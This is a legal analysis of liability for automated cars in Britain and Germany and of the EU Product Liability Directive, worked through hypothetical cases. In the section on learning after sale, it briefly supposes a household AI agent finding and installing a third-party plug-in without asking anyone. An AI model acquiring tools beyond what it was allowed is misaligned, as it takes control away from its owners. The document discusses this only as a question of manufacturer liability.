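A bystander in Angulo's position would have been much better off under this rule. Angulo had to prove a defect in a federal trial, and Tesla owes only a third of the compensation. A British insurer would owe the whole sum without a trial about the car's design. The insurer, not the victim, would then have to argue with the manufacturer. However, the rule covers only automated vehicles, so it wouldn't help the victims of a level 2 car like McGee's.

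The 2024 Act will also simplify the test for when the insurer is liable. The 2018 text applies when a car "does not need to be monitored", which invites argument about how capable the car was. Under the amended version, liability will depend on whether an authorised feature was on.

### One journey, second by second

Suppose Anna's car has a self-driving feature that is authorised for motorways and gives its user ten seconds to take over. She is reading with the feature on when the car enters thick fog, which is outside its authorised conditions, and signals that she must take control. She keeps reading, the car slows to a stop in its lane, and a van hits it from behind.

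| Time | Event | Criminal law | Civil law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00:00 | Anna drives to the motorway | Anna answers as driver | Anna is liable if careless, and her insurer pays |
| 8:20:00 | She switches the feature on | Anna is immune; the regulator can sanction the company | The insurer pays without proof of fault |
| 8:50:00 | The car issues a transition demand | Anna is still immune | The insurer still pays |
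| 8:50:10 | The ten seconds end and the car begins to stop | Anna's immunity ends, with one exception | Depends on whether the feature still counts as on |
| 8:50:25 | The van hits the stationary car | Anna may face a driving charge | Depends on the same point |

Anna is safe from prosecution during the ten seconds, when the car must keep driving safely and legally. After that, she can be guilty of an offence because of what the car does. Ignoring the demand isn't itself a crime, and she would have committed no offence if the car had parked legally at the side of the road. But the Commissions expected that a user whose car stops in a motorway lane would be liable for stopping there unnecessarily, and perhaps for careless or dangerous driving.

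Under the exception, Anna regains her immunity if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with an unresponsive user, which its authorisation requires it to do. This may not help her much, because the Commissions thought a controlled stop in lane would be the minimum acceptable response. If the regulator agrees, a car that stops gently in front of a van may have met its legal requirements, in which case Anna will be responsible for the result.

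Anna must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended, or that the car hadn't issued a proper demand. If she relies on the car's failure to cope, under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, the evidence is likely to be in the car's data. The Commissions recommended that cars record when a feature goes on and off, and that the company make relevant data available to users and insurers.

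The civil position is less clear than the criminal one. The insurer's automatic liability depends on the feature being on. The Commissions assumed that a feature would go off when the transition period ended, but the final Act leaves this to each authorisation. If Anna's feature counts as on until the car stops, the van driver can claim without proving fault. If it went off at 8:50:10, the van driver may have to prove that Anna was negligent, which shouldn't be difficult when she ignored an alarm. Her motor insurance would normally pay in either case.

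The difference matters more for Anna's own injuries. Suppose they cost £40,000 and a court decides that she was 75% responsible. With the feature on, her insurer owes her £10,000. With the feature off, the insurer owes her nothing under the 2018 rule, and she needs to find someone else to sue. To reach the 75% figure, the court must treat the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault and weigh it against Anna's. The insurer rule mostly avoids comparing a person with a program, but the court has to make that comparison when the injured person is partly to blame.

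If Anna had taken the wheel at 8:50:08, she would have become the driver immediately, but she would still have had some protection from liability for the car's earlier mistakes. In the Commissions' example, a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and the human takes over while facing oncoming traffic. That person commits no offence as long as their own driving from then on is as good as a careful and competent driver's.

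### How safe is safe enough

The Secretary of State can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in a public consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act requires the principles to aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent human drivers", and the Department chose an equal level.

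The careful and competent standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier consultation still thought it was too low for machines. The Department answered that nobody had defined or measured a higher standard, and that asking for more than the new international rules would delay cars that could save lives. It cited research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver in the United States. It also acknowledged that results from one American operator may not apply to others or to Britain.

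The ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, driving predictably and taking particular care around the road users most at risk. The Department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time, and collision statistics are available only after the decision to authorise a car.

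In Kaplow's terms, "acceptably safe" is a standard, and "was the feature on?" is close to a rule. The British scheme applies the standard once, before the car is on the road, and the rule to each journey after that. Drivers and magistrates never have to decide what "careful and competent" means for a machine, because the minister decides it with more time and better evidence than they have.

This makes the minister's evidence very important, and much of it will come from the applicant. In 2025 the Department for Transport asked whether people agreed with its plan for using the principles before cars go on the road. Of the 53 who answered, 45% agreed and 23% disagreed. Some critics said the approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, with less independent scrutiny than new medicines or learner drivers get.

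### The UN regulation and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, a week after the draft principles appeared, a UN Economic Commission for Europe forum, whose member governments write vehicle rules shared by many countries, adopted the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would enter into force about a month later, although the Department for Transport had expected early 2027. The regulation's benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver.

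A manufacturer must show that its system is free from unreasonable risk. It does so mainly through a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. Nuclear and oil companies have used safety cases for years.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will stop for a child who runs out 20 metres ahead on a road with a 30 mph limit. At 30 mph the car covers 13.4 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react, it travels 6.7 metres before braking. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 11.2 metres, so the car stops after about 18 metres, short of the child. The manufacturer might support its claim with simulations, track tests with a dummy and recordings from trials on real roads.

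An assessor can challenge any part of this. For example, on a wet road the car might brake at only 5 metres per second squared and would then need almost 25 metres to stop. The manufacturer would have to make the car drive more slowly in rain, restrict where it operates, or argue that the situation is rare enough to accept.

An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds for a transition demand, which an inspector can check with a stopwatch. A safety case has no equivalent pass mark. Regulators still have good reasons to use one, because no list of tests can cover everything that happens on a road, and manufacturers can design a car to do well on a known list. The new regulation also requires audits of the company's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and data storage in every vehicle.

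The legal line is as sharp as before for the person in the car. For the regulator, where the line falls now depends partly on how convincing the manufacturer's safety case is, and two competent assessors could disagree about the same car. Manufacturers also regain some of the influence they have under the SAE scale, because they write the safety case, but they have to defend it to someone who can reject it. The Commissions recommended that a senior person sign the safety case and face criminal penalties if they did not take proper care to make it correct and complete.

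The Secretary of State can also vary, suspend or withdraw a car's approval after sale if the car no longer passes the test, for instance after a bad software update. A user who couldn't reasonably have known about the change to the approval keeps the immunity.

A manufacturer can still avoid the test by keeping a very capable system at level 2, as Tesla did, and never applying for authorisation. The main pressure against this is commercial, because owners can legally stop watching the road only in an authorised car. The Commissions also recommended making it a crime to call an unauthorised feature "self-driving", or to market it in a way likely to make drivers think they needn't watch the road. The Act contains two marketing offences, which should let authorities act against a misleading name earlier than California's regulators did with "Autopilot".

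### Does the handover bring the grey zone back?

The argument for a single bright line was that people either pay attention or don't. In a handover, a person has to go from not paying attention to paying attention within seconds, just when the car has met something it can't handle. Critics can say that this brings back the half-attentive human the line was meant to remove.

The evidence on timing partly supports them. The Commissions cited a research review in which some studies found ten seconds' warning adequate, but there was no accepted figure. The time a person needs to take over depends on the traffic, the light, their alertness and what they were doing. Some of those consulted doubted that taking over a moving car could ever be safe without much longer warning, because people tire when they are disengaged and lose their skills when they drive less. A substantial minority wanted to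 reserve the label "self-driving" for cars that can get out of live traffic and stop safely when nobody responds. That would have removed most of the problem but excluded many of the systems manufacturers were building.

The Commissions replied that responding to a loud, vibrating alarm is much easier than watching for hazards, and that the law can reasonably require it of someone who is reading. The handover also has a definite beginning and end, which the car can record. The user is immune until it ends, and afterwards the car must still cope as safely as it can. A court asks whether the alarm met the requirements and whether the time had run out, rather than how attentive Anna was in general.

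This is a good answer about proof, but it is less convincing about whether Anna could have prevented the crash. A person who needs twelve seconds to take over loses the immunity after ten, just like one who never looks up. If the period is too short for many ordinary users, the user will be blamed for a mistake in the authorisation. The Commissions declined to set a length and left each company to justify its own. The Department for Transport left the handover out of its draft safety principles and plans to cover it elsewhere in the regulations.

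## Germany's liability rules for highly automated cars

In Germany, the person in the driving seat is still the driver when a self-driving feature is on, even while reading a newspaper, but has fewer duties. In Britain, that person stops being the driver once an authorised feature is on. Under German law, automation makes little difference to anyone the car injures. They can claim from the same insurer, without proving carelessness or a defect, whether a person or software was steering.

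Germany's liability rules for highly automated cars are in the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). Parliament added provisions for automated driving in 2017 and for driverless operation in 2021.

### What the human must do

A driver using a level 2 system has the same duties as any other driver. The 2017 rules apply from level 3 upward. Section 1a allows a driver to use an automated driving function only as intended, so a driver may not use a motorway system on a country road. George McGee would have broken that rule on Card Sound Road if his Tesla had been a level 3 car.

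To fall under section 1a, a car must be able to obey traffic law, recognise when a human needs to take over, and warn the driver in good time. The driver must be able to override it at any moment. The manufacturer must formally declare that the car meets these conditions, and the automated function must also comply with international rules or have EU approval. A manufacturer therefore can't bring a car under section 1a just by assigning it an automation level.

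Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. The driver must take over if the system issues a transition demand, or if the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer exist.

According to a Bundestag paper on the 2017 rules, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, judged case by case. A German court therefore has to decide whether the driver should have reacted sooner, whereas a British court will be able to check whether a set transition period had run out. The Bundestag reports that the Bundesrat, the parliamentary chamber of the German states, objected in 2017 that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver.

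The 2021 rules, in sections 1d to 1l, cover level 4. The central condition is that the vehicle can drive "independently within a defined operating area" (Library of Congress translation, 2021). The Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve the vehicle, and a separate authority must approve the area. Instead of a driver, the law requires a "technical supervision", a human who can switch the vehicle off and approve certain manoeuvres from a distance but doesn't have to watch it constantly.

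If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and a driverless car can pass only by crossing a solid white line, the car must stop in the safest place it can find, with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a way round, sends the supervisor enough data to judge it, and moves only if the supervisor approves. For that manoeuvre, a car that had been acting alone drops to step 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and stay safely stopped.

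Some cars are built with a dormant automated function that no applicable international rule yet describes. Section 1h of the Act allows its activation on German roads only with a special permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority. A software update after sale therefore can't by itself lawfully turn a level 2 car into a level 3 car.

### Who is liable

Section 7 makes the vehicle's keeper strictly liable if the car kills or injures someone or damages property while in operation. The keeper is, roughly, whoever runs the car at their own expense, usually the owner. The only general defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, a technical defect or an error in the car's automation doesn't normally count as force majeure. Victims can claim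 directly from the keeper's insurer.

Keeper liability applies regardless of a car's level of autonomy, and it already covered every ordinary car. Unlike Britain's insurer rule, it also helps a pedestrian hit by a level 2 car. Vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h are exempt. That exemption would have covered many driverless shuttles, so legislators amended section 8 to deny it to vehicles driving autonomously.

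Under section 18 the driver is also liable, unless they prove that the harm was not their fault. Fault depends on the driver's duties under section 1b, so this presumption of fault becomes easier to rebut as the car takes over more of the driving. At level 4 there is no driver, so the presumption does not apply. The technical supervisor is liable only under general tort law, and the claimant has to prove carelessness.

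The Act caps these claims, and the cap depends on the degree of automation:

| Limit per accident | Ordinary car or level 2 | Level 3 function in use, or level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | €5 million | €10 million |
| Property damage | €1 million | €2 million |

Suppose a car hits a group of people whose losses total €8 million. If a level 2 system was on, the cap in section 12 reduces every payment in proportion, so each victim gets 62.5% of their loss. If a level 3 function was on and its use caused the harm, they can recover everything. The level of automation therefore affects a victim's claim only in very large accidents. Victims can seek any shortfall under ordinary tort law, which has no such cap, if they can prove that someone was at fault.

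### One collision at three levels

In a hypothetical case, a company car fails to react to a narrowed motorway lane and hits Miriam, who is repairing the road, causing her losses of €600,000. The company is the car's keeper, and its employee Jonas is in the driving seat when the car operates at level 2 or 3.

- At level 2, the car is steering itself and Jonas is looking at his phone.
- At level 3, he is looking at his phone with the automated function on, and the car issues no transition demand.
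- At level 4, the car is empty. It has stopped at the roadworks and proposed a way round, and Lea, the technical supervisor, has approved it.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays Miriam first | Company's insurer | Company's insurer | Company's insurer |
| Is the human liable too? | Yes, Jonas can't disprove fault | Not if Jonas shows he had no reason to take over | Only if the claimant proves that Lea was careless |
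| Whom the insurer can pursue | The manufacturer, if a defect contributed | The manufacturer, if it can prove a defect | The manufacturer, and possibly Lea |
| What the car must record | Nothing under section 63a | Changes of control, transition demands and faults | Far more, including Lea's approval and the software version |

A person hit by a highly automated car in Germany doesn't need to establish whether the driver or the system was driving. They have to show that the car hit them and what they lost, and the insurer can reduce the payment only if they were partly to blame. Any dispute about who or what was driving takes place afterwards and doesn't involve the injured person.

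Motor insurance normally covers the driver as well as the keeper, so at level 2 the insurer will probably bear the loss. The insurer could still argue, as the plaintiffs did in Miami, that the design encouraged Jonas to stop watching, but the manufacturer would answer that watching was his job.

Section 63a requires a level 3 car to store its position and the time, taken from satellite navigation, whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the car develops a technical fault. Suppose a car with Jonas in the driver's seat hits Miriam, and a colleague calls an ambulance at 14:20. If the last entry in the log shows the system taking over at 14:02:10, the system was in control when the car hit Miriam and had not asked Jonas to take over.

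That doesn't quite clear Jonas, because he also had to react to obvious circumstances. Someone could argue that a long row of flashing warning signs was obvious even to a man looking at his phone. The log doesn't help settle this, since it doesn't record what he was doing or what he could see. The manufacturer has a strong reason to raise the point when the insurer tries to recover its money.

Suppose the car did issue a transition demand at 14:20:22, and hit Miriam nine seconds later with the system still in control. That is less than the ten-second minimum in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which both level 3 systems approved in Germany meet. The short warning helps Jonas but doesn't decide the case, because German law requires him to take over without culpable hesitation. The court must still decide whether he should have made better use of the nine seconds. The recorder shows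 when the demand came, but section 63a doesn't require it to log a collision, so proving the nine-second interval requires other evidence of when the car hit Miriam, such as a dashcam recording.

If Jonas is hurt, he is much worse off than Miriam. Section 8 excludes keeper liability towards anyone who was "active" in operating the vehicle, and section 1a still calls him the driver, so he would probably have no claim under section 7 and would have to prove a defect. A passenger in the level 4 car would not face this obstacle, and neither would a British user-in-charge. For the person in the seat, the important line in Germany is therefore between levels 3 and 4.

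The comparison between human and machine also comes up if Miriam is driving her own van. When two vehicles collide, section 17 divides the loss between their keepers, mainly according to how far each vehicle caused it. A keeper can normally avoid paying a share by proving that the accident was unavoidable despite every possible care. That defence fails if the accident resulted from a fault in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment, so the company can't rely on it even if nobody could have foreseen the software's mistake.

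### What the recorders leave out

Section 63a requires a level 3 car to log who was in control. It doesn't require a record of what the car had detected, although Tesla's data showed this in the Miami case. The log must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

At level 4, section 1g requires the keeper to store data including speed, acceleration, weather, software version, the quality of the radio link and every command from outside. The car must store this data whenever the supervisor intervenes and in accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. In Miriam's case, the data should show when Lea approved the manoeuvre and how fast the car then moved, although the statutory list doesn't expressly include what the sensors detected. Anyone who needs the data for a claim can demand it from the keeper, and the manufacturer must build the car so that the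 keeper can store it.

### Should the keeper's insurer pay for the manufacturer's mistakes?

If the software alone caused Miriam's injuries, the company did nothing wrong, yet its insurer pays €600,000 and may raise its premiums. Through their premiums, keepers as a group pay for defects that only manufacturers can fix. The doubled caps add to the problem because they raise the keeper's maximum liability as human control falls.

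Defenders of the system can answer that the insurer, after paying Miriam, can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. She doesn't have to wait for that dispute to be settled, and the insurer is far better equipped for it than she is, since it has lawyers, engineers and perhaps a dozen similar cases.

In practice, insurers' recovery claims are often slow, and often fail because the insurer can't prove a specific breach of duty, according to the Bundestag's research service. The systems are complex and access to their data is limited. Uncertainty about what insurers may see under data protection law can cause further delay. Proving that the system was driving doesn't prove that it was defective, since a careful human driver might have hit the victim too. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, is meant to make defects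 easier to prove.

The research service also reports that the cost of accidents is expected to move from keepers and insurers to manufacturers. That depends on the recovery claims succeeding. If most fail, German law will have protected victims well while putting little financial pressure on the companies that write the software.

### Reform without test cases

The 2017 provisions used the terms "highly or fully automated" driving, which came from a five-step German scale. The government's original bill linked them to steps 3 and 4 of that scale, although the Bundestag's research service equates them with SAE level 3 alone. A reform bill replaced both terms with "automated", with the stated aim of more consistent wording (Bundesrat, 2025). The Bundestag passed it on 26 March 2026 and the Bundesrat approved it on 8 May (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und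 anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). The duties in section 1b and the basic liability rules remain as described here.

A 2025 regulation also allows remote driving, in which a person elsewhere controls the vehicle. A technical supervisor such as Lea, by contrast, approves manoeuvres that the car then carries out itself. The same car might now have software, a supervisor or a remote driver in charge at different points in one journey. Miriam's claim against the keeper would be the same each time, but the insurer would look to different parties to recover its money.

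Courts have had little chance to test these rules. The research service cited no decision about a level 3 or level 4 crash in its May 2026 review. The nearest recent case concerned a sale and did not settle who pays after a collision. On 30 April 2026 the regional court in Regensburg dismissed a buyer's claim to undo the online purchase of a car, in a dispute that involved assistance systems braking for no reason (LG Regensburg, 2026).

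Germany also has few highly automated cars that could be involved in a crash. By April 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority had approved only two level 3 systems, and no level 4 vehicle had an operating permit. Mercedes-Benz's system worked at up to 95 km/h, behind another car in the right-hand motorway lane, and BMW's at up to 60 km/h. Each cost about €6,000 extra. Early in 2026 both companies said they were dropping level 3 from their new models because of high costs and weak demand. Mercedes-Benz turned to an advanced level 2 system instead.

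Nothing in those explanations suggests that liability was the reason for the retreat, but the retreat changes who carries the risk. Drivers of the new models must again watch the road at all times, and courts will presume them at fault under section 18 if they don't prevent a crash. Their victims can still claim against the keeper, up to the lower cap.

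## The EU Product Liability Directive and its presumptions

The new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) should help German insurers prove defects. It keeps manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, as they have been since 1985, but expressly includes software and lets courts presume a defect in several situations. An insurer that has taken over a victim's claim can use the same rules.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to implement them in national law. The 1985 rules still govern products that reached the market earlier.

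The Directive does not grade products by autonomy. A court asks whether the product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect and, if the problem arose in the software after sale, whether the manufacturer still had control over it. It asks the same questions about a thermostat that follows a timetable and an AI agent that runs a household. The Directive also contains presumptions that help claimants prove their case.

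### Software as a product

Lawyers argued for years about whether the 1985 rules covered software that came without a disc or a device. Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs on a phone, runs in the cloud or is sold by subscription. Whoever develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls the service. A voice assistant that operates kitchen appliances is one example. The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

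The Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, exclude information from the definition of a product, which matters a great deal for AI. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and the Court held that this bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

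If a household AI agent turns off the heating in a frost, software has caused the damage. If the agent tells its owner that she can safely turn off the heating, and she does, the manufacturer can argue that only information was at fault. She would answer that the recital's examples of information are e-books and media files, and that a program which generates dangerous advice is malfunctioning software. Her argument seems better, but courts have yet to decide. If manufacturers win, liability will again depend on whether a machine advises or acts.

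### Learning after sale, and who controls the software

A court judging whether a product is defective must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to learn after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The manufacturer therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody programmed the machine to do what it did. California has barred a similar defence by statute.

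A product isn't defective just because it learns. An agent that learns to close the blinds too early, for example, is annoying but safe. But a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. As in Florida, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a user's lapse of concentration.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. This makes sense for a bicycle, which the manufacturer can't alter after sale. The new Directive removes the defence for software that the manufacturer still controls, which includes software it can update, either itself or through another company. The manufacturer is then liable for harmful updates and for defects that develop as an algorithm learns. It is also liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, but not if it supplied the update and the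 owner didn't install it.

Control is much easier to prove than autonomy. A company either can or can't update an AI agent, whether the agent is discussing hotels or booking one. The difficult cases will probably involve tools from other companies. Under the Directive, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or recommending certain brands. If an agent finds a third party's plug-in online and installs it without asking anyone, a court will have to decide whether the manufacturer authorised this by giving the agent the ability to do it.

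The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, and under the recitals an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. But unless product safety rules set their own test, a change is substantial only if it creates or alters a risk and wasn't foreseen in the manufacturer's first risk assessment. A manufacturer could therefore keep the original deadline by writing a very broad risk assessment.

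### Disclosure and the five triggers

By default, the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, and a defendant may have to compile new documents. Defendants can request evidence from claimants too.

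Article 10 of the Directive then sets out five situations in which the court must presume part of the claim.

1. The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. The court presumes a defect.
2. The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. The court presumes a defect. Such requirements include any legal duty to build in logging, and some of the EU AI Act's duties may count as well.
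3. An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. The court presumes a defect. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
4. The claimant has established a defect, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The court presumes the causal link.
5. Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that the missing element is likely. The court presumes whichever element is missing, or both.

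The defendant can rebut each presumption by disputing that its conditions are met or by disproving the presumed fact, for example by showing that something else caused the damage. It can also prove a defence, such as that compliance with the law caused the defect, or that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect (the development risk defence).

### A burst pipe

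In spring 2027, Marta buys a household AI agent in a country that has adopted the new rules. The agent runs on its maker's servers and on a small hub in her flat, and controls her heating and some of her shopping. During a mild autumn it learns that it can save money by turning the heating off completely when she goes away. In January she leaves for five days, the agent turns the heating off, and the temperature falls to −11°C. A kitchen pipe freezes and bursts.

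| Marta's loss | Amount | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor and furniture | €18,000 | Yes |
| Recovery of family photos from a flooded computer | €600 | Yes, because the data are private |
| Laptop she used only for work | €1,200 | No, because its use was exclusively professional |
| The agent's hub | €250 | No, because it is part of the defective product |
| Expensive electricity contract the agent signed that week | €700 | No, because this is pure economic loss |

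Marta can claim €18,600 of her €20,750. Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't result from injury, property damage or data loss. Her downstairs neighbour Paul, whose ceiling is ruined, has his own claim against the maker, although he never bought or used the agent.

Marta has a plumber's report, weather records and a screenshot showing that the heating went off on Tuesday. The agent's maker suggests that her boiler failed. Without the presumptions, she would have to show that the agent turned the heating off and that a product as safe as the public can expect would have left it on. Much of the evidence is in the maker's logs, and some is in a model that even the maker may be unable to explain.

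Suppose the court thinks there is a 65% chance that a defect in the agent caused the flood, a 25% chance that the boiler failed and a 10% chance that Marta changed a setting by mistake. Many national courts require a high degree of probability, so she could lose even though her explanation is by far the most likely. Under the fifth trigger, 65% should be enough, although the Directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage.

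| Trigger | What Marta can show | How the maker can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to disclose | The court ordered the maker to hand over its logs and it didn't | Prove from other evidence that the agent was safe |
| Breach of a safety rule | The law required the agent to log its commands and it didn't | Show that the rule did not apply or that the agent complied |
| Obvious malfunction | The agent turned off the heating in a hard frost | Argue that saving energy in an empty flat is what the agent is for |
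| Typical damage | The agent was defective, and unheated pipes freeze | Show that the boiler had already failed |
| Excessive difficulty | The case turns on machine learning, and a defect is likely | Contest the difficulty, the likelihood or both |

The claimant needs only one of the routes to a presumed defect. The recitals seem to reserve obvious malfunction for cases where nobody could seriously dispute the defect. If the maker hands over thousands of pages of logs that don't explain the decision, excessive difficulty is probably her best route. She has to argue, but not prove, that proof is excessively difficult, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. It isn't certain that a presumed defect counts as an established one for the fourth trigger, so she would be wise to ask the court to presume the causal link under the fifth as well.

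The maker could still rebut the presumed causal link if the logs show that the boiler lost pressure two hours before the agent sent any command. Evidence that the agent learned the behaviour after she bought it wouldn't help the maker, which controlled the software throughout. The development risk defence also looks weak, because the maker could have tested the agent in a simulated frost. A clause in the terms of service excluding liability has no effect against her.

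If the agent warned Marta of frost on Tuesday and asked whether to turn the heating off anyway, and she tapped "yes" without reading the message, the court may reduce her compensation for her own fault. If it puts her share of the fault at half, she receives €9,300. To set that share, the court must compare a person with a program, as in Britain and Germany.

If the water ruined Paul's ceiling, Marta's carelessness would not reduce what the maker owes him. Article 13 of the Directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed to the damage. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the bystanders in Miami all of their compensation, not just a third of it, and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee.

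### Do the presumptions go too far?

Manufacturers object that claimants in AI cases could routinely rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty. The recitals treat machine learning as a sign of technical complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to prove the difficulty. In practice, they argue, the manufacturer would have to prove that its product was safe. Even a careful company could find that hard, because developers often can't explain why a model did something.

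The disclosure rules have also drawn criticism. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) objected to them on grounds of procedural fairness in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and predicted in *Product liability extended* that people would become more willing to sue. In January 2026, the Bundesrat pointed to the costs for manufacturers, especially component makers.

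The European Union argues in the recitals that the burden of proof has not been reversed, because the claimant must still show a likely defect or a likely causal link. The defendant can contest everything, including whether the claim is as difficult to prove as the claimant alleges. If the court in Marta's case had found a 30% chance that the agent was responsible, she would have lost despite the complexity of the software.

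This is a good answer when there is a plausible rival explanation, such as the boiler. It is less reassuring when the agent clearly caused the damage and the dispute is about whether its behaviour was unsafe, because the result will then depend heavily on how strictly each court reads "likely". Still, the presumptions favour companies that keep useful records, since a clear log is the cheapest way to rebut a claim. They also make the consequence of missing evidence predictable, which it was not in the Miami trial.

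### Which countries are ready

The Directive is meant to produce the same rules across the EU, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 member states, found very uneven progress in writing it into national law less than four months before the deadline.

| Position in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
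| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since met the deadline. The Bundestag passed its law in October, and the new rules apply from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Sweden will be about three weeks late. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Riksdag, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee backed the bill on 19 November, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. Austria is further behind. Its consultation closed on 12 November, and five days before the deadline the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky,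 2026). Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, thinks the new liability matters more to small software businesses than the AI Act does.

The European Commission can take governments to court for missing a directive's deadline, starting with a letter of formal notice. *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that governments had two months to respond to the letters sent over other directives in September 2026. Enforcement against governments does little for someone in Marta's position, because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that missed the deadline, she would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must read in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. She might also sue the state for its delay.

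National laws will differ even where governments met the deadline. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the fifth trigger, and Reed Smith questions whether the Directive permits this. Countries also differ on whether to keep the development risk defence. Covington (2025), another law firm, lists nine that are keeping it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The maker of Marta's agent might therefore have this defence in Munich but not in Helsinki.

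### Two designs that the EU abandoned

The EU considered rules that would have depended more directly on what an AI system does. On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution proposing a regulation on the liability of operators, the people or companies that have some control over an AI system's risks and benefit from its use. Operators of high-risk systems, which an annex would list exhaustively, would have been strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses. Operators of all other systems would have been presumed at fault unless they proved they had taken proper care.

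This scheme divided systems into two tiers by risk, which depended on the severity and likelihood of harm, the context of use and the degree of autonomy in the system's decisions. Parliament also barred operators from arguing that an autonomous process had caused the harm, so autonomy could raise an operator's liability but never excuse it. A list of high-risk systems would have been easy for courts to apply, but it would have needed updating, and a general-purpose agent that both writes emails and controls a boiler would be hard to place on it.

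The scheme would also have put ordinary users at risk of liability. Paul could probably have claimed against Marta as an operator. If her agent was not on the high-risk list, she would have had to prove that she chose a suitable system, monitored it and kept it updated. Under the Directive, he claims against the company that designed the agent.

The Parliament can ask for legislation, but only the Commission can normally propose it. In September 2022 the Commission took a different approach. It proposed a revised product liability directive that would hold manufacturers strictly liable, and a separate AI Liability Directive that would make fault easier to prove. It planned to reconsider strict liability for operators after five years.

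The AI Liability Directive would have applied to anyone whose fault led an AI system to cause harm, including professional users. Suppose a letting company uses the same agent to heat a whole building, sets it to maximum savings and ignores its frost alerts. The agent works as designed, so it may have no defect, and the tenants must prove under ordinary rules that the company's carelessness caused the damage. Under the 2022 proposal, tenants who had proved a relevant breach of duty could have asked the court to presume that the breach led to the agent's decision, if this was reasonably likely. For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the court could have applied the presumption only if it also found that proving the link was excessively difficult. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence only for high-risk systems.

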